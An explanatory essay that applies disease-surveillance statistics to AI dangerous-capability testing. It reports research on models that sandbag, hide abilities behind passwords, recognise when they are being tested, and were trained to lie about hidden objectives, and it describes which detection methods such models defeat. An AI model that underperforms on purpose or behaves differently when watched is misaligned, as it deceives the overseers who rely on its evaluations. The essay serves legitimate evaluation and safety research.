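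Analysts used satellite images to find out which of the closed villages were inhabited. More sewage sampling in the capital could not have shown this. *Finding inhabited settlements and tracking vaccination progress* (Higgins, Adamu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. In Borno, grass grows quickly in the rainy season and covers the paths and courtyards of abandoned villages, while people who stay keep theirs clear. The analysts examined 11,927 settlements and judged that 8,062 were fully inhabited and 3,203 abandoned at the end of 2017.

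Soldiers had visited 1,631 of these settlements and recorded whether anyone lived there. The satellite method correctly identified 94% of the inhabited settlements but only 63% of the empty ones. Mistaking an empty settlement for an inhabited one is the safer error, because it wastes a journey, while the opposite mistake can leave children unvaccinated.

The analysts compared this map with GPS records from vaccination teams to estimate how many children the teams had not reached. Their estimate for children under five fell from 337,411 at the end of 2016 to 157,256 a year later. They attributed about 30% of this drop to families leaving closed areas, assuming that these families had moved to places where vaccinators could reach them.

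Armed civilian guards accompanied vaccinators into partly accessible areas, and soldiers vaccinated children and looked for paralysis in the most dangerous ones. The programme also recruited residents of closed areas as informants, who reported suspected cases by mobile phone and helped families bring the child somewhere safe for testing. They covered 5,691 settlements, including 1,010 that no other form of surveillance had reached.

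### Certification in 2020

The Borno cases restarted the three-year wait for the whole African region. The last of the four children became paralysed on 21 August 2016. Nigeria submitted its evidence in August 2019. The regional commission accepted it in June 2020 and certified the region free of wild poliovirus that August. Nightingale and colleagues estimated a 98% probability that Nigeria was free of type 1 by then.

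The commission had better evidence than WHO had in 2015. A special round of sewage sampling in Borno and Yobe in 2017 found no poliovirus of concern. Surveillance also kept finding vaccine-derived type 2 virus, which served as a positive control. Kalkowska and Thompson took these detections as a sign that the system was working, though the detections were evidence of that only in the places where the virus was found.

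In 2020, vaccinators still could not reach about 30,000 children under five in Borno. The children and their families might have been numerous enough to sustain the virus, but they lived in scattered pockets across several districts. Surveillance has not detected wild type 1 poliovirus in Nigeria since 2016.

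## What zero successes in a capability test prove

If a model fails a hazardous task n times in a row, testers can bound its success rate with the same arithmetic that veterinary surveyors applied to herds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, and the largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

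$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 520 attempts with no successes, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Excluding a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 attempts with no successes. A rinderpest team with perfect tests needed 299 herds for the same reason, and WOAH rounded that number to 300.

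### How much a clean result should shift the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Kaur compares two hypotheses: either the model produces harmful outputs at a worrying rate p, or it does so at half that rate. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

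$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a value of 0.1 divides them by ten. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, the value is 0.07, so someone who started with even odds should be 93% confident in the lower rate. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the value is 0.77 and confidence rises only to 56%. The table gives the number of prompts Kaur calculates for several standards of evidence.

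| Standard for a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Has less than a 5% chance of occurring at the worrying rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold before approving release.

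Kaur's comparison needs more prompts than a claim of absence, because a rate is harder to distinguish from half that rate than from zero. At p = 1%, cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts in Kaur's comparison, but 230 if the alternative is a rate of zero, as it is for an extinct disease.

Lower rates take more prompts to detect, so any limit on testing sets a rate below which a clean result means very little. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, a clean result can halve the odds only if the rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000, and can cut them a hundredfold only if it is above about 9 in 100,000. Nobody has measured the rate for help with biological weapons, so Kaur does not claim that it falls below this boundary. For any harm that does, Kaur argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

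The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and it depends on the task. Short questions cost so little to run that a test could exceed it. But GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working browser exploit, and 299 attempts of that length would take about a year if run one at a time, though a company could run many at once.

Kaur also shows that a better search can replace many prompts. Suppose an expert's campaign of attacks would succeed 90% of the time against a model with the worrying trait and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark on which a 0.1% success rate would be worrying. These figures are illustrative, and to learn the real success rate against a model with the trait, a tester has to try the campaign on a model known to have it. Even if the expert sends 100 messages during the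 campaign, they count as one trial, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. The smallest has 250 prompts and the largest 2,100. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to exclude a 1% rate with 95% confidence, but none has enough to exclude a 0.1% rate. A model with a 0.1% rate of harmful outputs would produce none on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time, and none on the largest suite 12% of the time.

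The suites are worse at comparing models. If one model's rate of harmful output is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take almost 3,700 prompts for each model.

This audit checks the suites' sample sizes, not their quality, and its harm rates are assumptions. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. AdvBench counts a refusal as a pass, so it measures willingness rather than ability, but the same arithmetic applies when testers count successes at a hazardous task.

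### Prompts that overlap

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that fails one version will probably fail the others, just as two cattle from the same herd are likely to have the same infection status. The usual correction divides n by a factor that depends on m, the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ, the correlation between results within a family:

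$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Kaur uses families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 as an illustration. Under those assumptions, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the 95% bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats the formula as a quick approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for published results.

The correlation may be much higher than 0.1. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) repeatedly ran AI agents on office tasks in which they could damage a company database. The correlation between runs of the same task was 0.21 in the main pool and 0.31 among the combinations of model and task that caused damage at least once. Khurdi also cites a correlation of 0.48 from an earlier benchmark, though it scored performance differently. At 0.48, 520 prompts in families of ten would count as only about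 98 independent prompts, and the bound would be roughly 3%. These correlations are for damage and general performance, so they only suggest what testers might find for a dangerous capability.

Testers can also miss a problem by asking each question only once. In Khurdi's development set, a single clean run missed a real problem 80% of the time. On one task, the most capable model caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs of that task to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage. Testers therefore have to divide their effort between asking more questions and repeating each one more often, just as rinderpest surveyors had to divide theirs between visiting more herds and testing more animals in each.

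Developers rarely publish enough information to make the correction. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out from this what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which matters because users receive individual answers. Kaur reviewed documents from nine developers and found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

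### Tests designed to show absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presumed that a model had a dangerous capability until testing showed otherwise, as veterinary statisticians do with disease. They replaced the design prevalence with a safety threshold for the model's success rate. They applied this method to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. For example, zero successes in 50 tasks excludes only success rates above 5.8%.

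Their method lets a tester allow for some successes by running more trials. Excluding a 1% success rate takes 299 trials if no successes are allowed and 473 if one is. A tester can also use a sequential test, which reassesses the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. However, no valid test can exclude a 1% rate at 95% confidence with fewer than 299 failures in a row.

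Testing more capabilities raises the chance of at least one false clearance. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of missing its capability, that chance is 40%. Cutting the permitted chance of a miss to 0.5% per test keeps the overall chance below 5%, but raises the number of trials required for each capability from 299 to 528.

Trials with human participants usually start from the opposite hypothesis, that the model makes no difference. A trial can then find "no significant effect" simply because it had too few participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. It also recommends recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. By this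 standard, the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cites would support a claim of "no uplift" only if its margin of error excluded a dangerous effect.

### No list of all possible prompts

A random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Rinderpest surveyors who had no list of herds could sample locations from a map instead. Nobody has a list or a map of every prompt, tool and sequence of instructions someone might use to get dangerous help from a model.

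Testers write prompts themselves, and these can differ greatly from what users write. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the real requests. This does not prove that the benchmarks miss dangerous prompts, because most of the real requests came from ordinary users. Kaur found no large public collection of requests from real attackers to compare the benchmarks with.

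Even with a complete description of the tasks, the type of claim matters. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves results for both average performance and performance on every possible input.

A limited test can measure a model's average performance across many settings if the settings overlap. Suppose a developer wants a model's average score on the biology questions that students, technicians and researchers each ask. If the groups ask many of the same questions, testers can draw from a shared pool and reweight the results for each group. The number of questions needed then depends mainly on how much the groups overlap and grows only slowly with the number of groups. Without overlap, it can grow in proportion to the number of groups, because testers can't use one group's results to estimate another's score.

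A claim about every input, such as "No prompt will make this model design a weapon", is much harder to support. Suppose there are 2^40 possible inputs, about a trillion, and a model behaves differently on one hidden block of 2,001. A tester who tries 137 million inputs has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block. If every input misses, the results are the same as for a model with no such block. Wu and colleagues prove that a limit on the model's complexity does not generally solve this, because a very simple program can contain the hidden block.

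Wu and colleagues show that, for one class of simple functions, any incorrect function gives wrong answers on half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it. Nobody has shown that dangerous capabilities in language models follow such a pattern. All these results also assume that the tester knows the full range of tasks, but testers don't know every task a misuser might attempt.

Statisticians who study unseen species face a similar problem. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule of three to many categories at once. If there are M possible categories, a simple 95% bound on how common any unseen one could be is the logarithm of 20M, divided by n. With 520 samples, this gives about 1.2% for 20 categories and 3.2% for a million. The bound therefore grows slowly with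 the number of categories, but that number must be known. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number is unlimited, no useful bound fixed before sampling can hold in every case. Bounds based on the data are still possible, but they require random samples, which testers cannot draw from future attackers.

### No natural design prevalence

The way infections spread gives disease surveyors some help in choosing a design prevalence. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses the level below which an infection can no longer sustain itself and tends to die out. A survey that rules out anything above this level has ruled out every infection that could sustain itself. *Lumpy skin disease*, a European Food Safety Authority report on a viral disease of cattle, instead simulated outbreaks and used a low estimate of how far they would spread,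 3.5% of herds, which in Albania would be about 6,900 herds.

This help is not always available. Nightingale and colleagues had no firm evidence of the lowest level at which polio could persist, so they chose a cautious, practical design prevalence. But a surviving infection has to keep infecting people or animals, so one too small to find this year may be large enough to find next year.

A model's ability does not spread as a virus does. If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts, it will have the same success rate next year unless somebody changes the model or the way people use it. Waiting therefore adds no evidence, and the ability will not disappear by itself, however low the rate. Developers have to set the threshold for an acceptable success rate based on the harm they want to prevent, which depends on how many attempts people will make and how much damage one success could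 do.

### People who choose their prompts and try again

If a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 520 attempts has a 95% chance of producing no successes. At the same rate, a million attempts by misusers would produce about 100 successes.

The gap is wider if even one success would be unacceptable. To keep the chance of any success in a million attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about one in 20 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58 million test attempts without a success. In general, testers would need about 58 times as many attempts as the misusers.

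Repeated attempts are most useful to someone who can recognise success. An attacker can run 10,000 candidate exploits and see which one works, but a novice with 10,000 laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may be no better off. A success rate of one in 10,000 could therefore matter a great deal for hacking but very little for novices using a model in biology, unless another tool can pick out the correct protocol.

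*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of retrying. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. This experiment measures willingness rather than ability, but a test with few attempts can miss a rare correct answer to a difficult question in the same way. The researchers also found that innocent changes of wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. People trying to misuse a model can look for the best wording, so the average rate across a test set may be far below the rate they achieve.

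*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict risk at a larger scale than was tested. It estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten most dangerous prompts. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it does not cover attackers who change their approach after each failure.

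Long tasks also raise the question of how much work an attacker loses after a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a four-step task. Each model started ten times from the beginning of each step and failed all 40 attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts a user could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, because it then has to pass all four steps in a row, but only ten if the model keeps its progress. Attackers can often save working code or partial results, so the lower figure may be more realistic for them. Both figures assume that the prepared starting points are at least as favourable as the ones a model would reach by itself.

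### Identical copies and cheap trials

Testing a model is in some ways easier than surveying cattle. Cattle differ in age, breed and exposure, so testing one reveals little about the next. Copies of a saved model version are identical, and testers can start each trial from the same conditions. They can also repeat a test years later if the developer keeps the version. India needed more than 100,000 people for one smallpox search, whereas Jones and colleagues used a model to generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances.

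Testers can also use more efficient methods than simple repetition. Angell and colleagues made altered versions of each model that were more likely to give harmful answers, then reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without an altered model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

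Such methods could move Kaur's boundary, which assumes independent trials at a fixed rate. Researchers have mostly used them to estimate how often a model produces behaviours that it is capable of but rarely shows. If a search with these methods still finds nothing, testers need to know whether it would have found the ability if the model had it.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but never an upper one. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have seen the model's best performance.

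Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It initially succeeded 5% of the time on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers on a Google project called Naptime then gave it better tools and instructions, and the same model succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt and 100% of the time when allowed several.

More trials with the original setup would have made the 5% estimate more precise but would not have revealed this. The rule of three has the same limitation, since it accounts for chance variation within one method of testing but not for better methods. Kaur agrees that a clean result is almost no evidence about whether a model could do something under any possible method, however many trials were run.

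But developers rarely need to answer that question to assess misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse tests only have to cover what people can get a model to do, so testers can succeed in principle if they are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. Developers have some advantages, including access to versions without safety training and the ability to train a model further. They lose these advantages if attackers obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Barnett and Thiergart thought the tests of 2024 fell short even without such a leak. They also argue that covering what people can get a model to do is not enough when the model acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

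A limit tied to a stated amount of effort is therefore still useful. Suppose experts with a specified set of tools and 200 hours per task had no successes in 300 independent attempts. A regulator could infer something from this about attackers with less skill and less time, but little about a government with a large budget.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how far an AI model's true danger might exceed the lower limit shown by tests. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that tests detect each level at some rate. If that rate is constant at r and the AI model is d units more dangerous than the tests have shown, the chance that the tests miss the whole gap is e^(−rd). When rd is 3, this chance is about 5%, so testers could exclude a gap of that size with 95% confidence. But r is hard to measure, particularly for abilities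 more dangerous than any the testers have seen.

Without that measurement, developers can leave a large margin between what a model can do in tests and what would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that was far too weak to cause a catastrophe, even though nobody could test every possible improvement to its tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers arguments that a model lacks a capability to be good evidence for weak systems, but less convincing as test results approach a danger threshold. The margin is therefore smallest for the most capable models, where wrongly concluding that a capability is absent would do the most harm.

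## Measuring what tests miss with models of known hidden ability

When testers fail to get a dangerous ability out of a model, they need to know how often the same effort would succeed on a model that has it. That rate is S, the sensitivity in the formula for a clean result. Testers can estimate S with positive controls, which for AI are reference models that have an ability they do not show by default. They apply their elicitation procedure to several of these models and count how often it recovers the ability. Supervisors in western Africa similarly checked that smallpox surveyors could find older children with pockmarks.

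Tests often miss an ability that nobody meant to hide. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Researchers know of only a few such natural examples, so they have had to make their own.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well on a task when the prompt contained a password and badly when it did not. They used the password to measure each model's hidden ability, then tried to recover that ability without it.

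Fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) worked best. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains less information. Training on one subject usually recovered hidden performance in others.

When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level that the password unlocked, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward a model's correct answers instead of supplying their own. This often worked, but not when the model started out so weak that it produced almost no correct answers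 to reward.

These results are least reassuring for the most advanced abilities, because nobody can supply good examples of work that no human expert can do. An expert can write a correct answer to a known laboratory problem, but good examples of novel weapon designs would be very hard to obtain.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made password-locked models that were harder to unlock. Fine-tuning still recovered their abilities, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not.

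### The auditing game

It is easier to recover an ability from a model known to be hiding one than to tell whether an unfamiliar model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder task. The UK AI Security Institute ran the study with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on at least one test unless they received a password. The other three were benign, but two had quirks that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team of similar size then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

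To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. This threshold worked much like a design prevalence, because the game was not built to measure whether the blue team could detect smaller gaps.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

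| Model | What it was hiding | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Ability on the hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised false alarms about all three benign models. In phase two, it again caught one sandbagging model and raised false alarms about two benign models. In its phase-one report, the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging, so this would have been a false clearance.

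The percentages may exaggerate how sure the team was. To win, it had to give at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to every benign one, so it had a reason to avoid percentages in between.

### How each method performed

Methods that rely only on a model's outputs did worst. Cedar's wrong answers looked like honest mistakes, while automated tools for reading transcripts found sinister patterns in the benign models. The team also tried sixteen system prompts (instructions that precede the user's message) and looked for unexpected improvements. Some, such as Bible verses, should have been useless, but many raised the scores of benign models at least as much as those of sandbagging models.

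Yew was the most instructive false alarm. It was a padded copy of a small model that the blue team had for comparison and knew to be benign. The padding made Yew look larger, so the team expected more from it and took its weakness as a sign of sandbagging. The theoretical paper *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) recommends including a genuinely weak model in such tests to expose this kind of error.

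Clinicians use multiple-choice tests to check whether patients are feigning memory loss. With four options per question, a patient who knows nothing should score about 25% by guessing, so one who scores 5% must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to choose answers by their position in the list instead of avoiding the correct one. A model that always picks the first option scores about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread across positions, so the test would not catch it.

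Probes did better in the auditing game. These simple classifiers detect patterns in a model's internal activity, in this case patterns associated with dishonesty. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them in Baobab and Oak. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their evidence against Cedar, so it cleared the model.

The best method was to fine-tune a model on one correct example from the test in question. This revealed Cedar's hidden ability, as its scores rose above the level its password unlocked. The team missed Oak's hidden ability because they ran out of time to prepare an example for the hacking exercises. They trained Oak on other tests, saw no improvement in hacking and became less suspicious. When the researchers later trained Oak on a hacking example, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

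Benign models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They advise developers to train a model on examples from each dangerous-capability test before relying on its score. A developer claiming that a model lacks a capability can then measure what the trained model can do, without first establishing whether the original was hiding anything. If the training also improves a model that wasn't sandbagging, that is less of a problem for this purpose, since the improvement shows what the model can do after very little training. Detection is still useful because, as AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging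 detection* points out, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

### What a handful of reference models can prove

Suppose a developer applies its elicitation procedure to five reference models and recovers the hidden ability in four. The best estimate of S is then 0.8. If the developer thought there was a 0.3 probability that a new model had the ability, and the procedure finds nothing, the probability of absence is

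$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3\times(1-0.8)}=0.92$$

That is a useful improvement on the developer's initial 0.70, but five models are too few to estimate S precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for four successes out of five is 0.28 to 0.99. If S is 0.28, the probability of absence is only 0.77, seven percentage points higher than before the procedure.

The table shows how the lower end of the interval changes with more reference models if the procedure still recovers 80% of the hidden abilities.

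| Abilities recovered | Lower end of the interval for S | Probability of absence at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The auditing game provides even less data. Training on one correct example worked on both sandbagging models, but two successes out of two are consistent with any sensitivity above about 0.16. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team cannot support quantitative guarantees.

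The interval also assumes that the reference models are independent and resemble the model under test. Cedar and Oak both came from Llama 3.3 70B, so they may share weaknesses. A bigger set made the same way would narrow the interval without fixing this problem.

The formula for closed villages in Borno, (1 − q)S, also applies here. In this case, q is the probability that a new model with the ability hides it in a way that none of the reference models represents and the procedure cannot overcome. Nobody knows how to estimate q, but if q were 0.5 and S were 0.8, the overall sensitivity would fall to 0.4 and the probability of absence would fall from 0.92 to 0.80.

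No major developer appears to publish what share of the hidden abilities in reference models its own elicitation recovers. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) describes trials with such models, but reports that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the model's sabotage capabilities.

### Artificial cases and real ones

The children's pockmarks came from the same virus the surveyors were looking for. Password-locked models, by contrast, are artificial, and nobody has a confirmed set of models that came to hide dangerous abilities on their own. Evaluators therefore can't check how well password-locked models imitate such models.

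Hidden abilities that arise naturally might be harder to catch than those in password-locked models, which follow a simple rule that a little training can undo. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had the rule from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. A model that underperformed in pursuit of a goal might also resist elicitation, for example by performing well only when it recognised that it was being trained.

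Models that decide for themselves when to underperform might also be easier to catch. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they did not have to reason about when to fail. A model that worked this out for itself might leave signs in its written reasoning. But evaluators may not be able to rely on such signs for long. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

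A method for detecting hidden ability can work on one reference model and fail on another. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that random changes to a model's parameters could improve the performance of sandbagging models, and called this a reliable signal of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after their game. In models that were simply told to underperform, the best level of noise roughly doubled accuracy. In Cedar and Oak, it raised accuracy by an average of 9% on tests where they were sandbagging and 4% where they were not, too small a difference to identify sandbagging reliably.

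The practice game showed the same thing. In it, the blue team read transcripts from simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. If the exercise had stopped there, reading transcripts would have looked like a fairly good test.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on an easy reference model shows only how weakly that model hides its ability. Its researchers look for models that keep withholding what they know under both prompting and training. A good reference model must also still have the ability, because otherwise a failed elicitation would count as a miss when there was nothing left to find.

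Realistic reference models are hard to make. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes models that the company had trained to lie about certain information but that readily admitted lying when pressed. Another model needed intensive extra training before it stopped confessing its hidden objective. Anthropic takes this difficulty as some evidence that its normal training is unlikely to produce subtle misalignment by accident. If so, p should be lower for a model that hides an ability without being trained to, but we know S no better than before.

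### Tests that the model can recognise

Language models can often tell that they are being tested. In this they are less like a virus than like the officials who suppressed smallpox reports, who knew that others were looking for the disease. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did better than its predecessors, but all three are older than today's leading models.

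This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. It also assumed that they answered honestly. A model could hide its ability to recognise tests by sandbagging on this one too, and Li and colleagues say nobody has checked for this.

Some models say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one test of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

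Cedar and Oak responded to passwords, so they underperformed whether or not they recognised a test. A procedure that recovers their hidden ability might still fail on a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test. The sensitivity measured on Cedar and Oak may therefore overstate how well the procedure would work on such a model.

Evaluators can try to make tests look like ordinary use, much as smallpox commissions made it harder for officials to prepare for their visits, but models seem to be getting better at telling the difference. A model also has no neighbours or junior staff who might reveal what it hides. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that a model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it is hiding an ability. A capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so anyone who infers absence from behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating.

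### Planting cases, looking inside and retraining

Evaluators have some options that epidemiologists lacked. The smallpox programme could secretly add vaccinia to a laboratory's samples, but it could not place a smallpox patient in a village. AI developers can create as many hidden abilities as they have the resources to build, and they can measure each one exactly by using the password. They can also give the same reference models to several teams, which would show how much the result depends on who does the search.

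Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method for finding the internal components involved in underperformance and changing how they work. To find them, the researchers compared a locked model's normal activity with its activity after they prefilled the start of its answer. They did not use the password, because a real evaluator would not have one. Researchers estimating a procedure's sensitivity need to take the same precaution, or their result will depend on knowledge that the procedure's users will lack.

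*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers another way to bring out withheld ability, using the model's internals. The paper acknowledges that its method requires access to the model's weights, and that anyone with that access can already use fine-tuning. Internal methods would add most where fine-tuning is weakest, on tasks for which nobody can write a correct example, but the reference models used so far mostly hide abilities that are easy to check. Taylor and colleagues tested only tasks with clear right answers, and earlier work at the institute had found that monitors struggled more on difficult tasks. Sensitivity measured on school-style science questions may therefore overstate how well the same tests would detect hidden ability in weapons research that takes months.

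Many outside testers cannot use the better methods because, as AISI notes, fine-tuning and probes require deeper access than they receive. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the replies has to rely on the methods that led the blue team to clear Cedar.

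## Testing open-weight models by further training

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and train it further, including to remove its refusals. The developer can't see what people ask their copies, stop them from switching off filters, or recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. A claim that an open-weight model lacks a dangerous capability therefore has to cover what the model can do after others have retrained it.

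### Refusals as a mask

A model that refuses to answer scores the same zero as one that can't, so refusals can hide an ability from testers, much as vaccination hid rinderpest from blood surveys.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much the refusals hide. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as a product:

$$\text{effective capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

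Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a harmless test of related knowledge. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests it answers. If a model has an accuracy of 0.7 and answers one dangerous request in ten, the product of accuracy and compliance is 0.07. If somebody trains it to answer every dangerous request, the product rises to 0.7, although the model knows no more than before.

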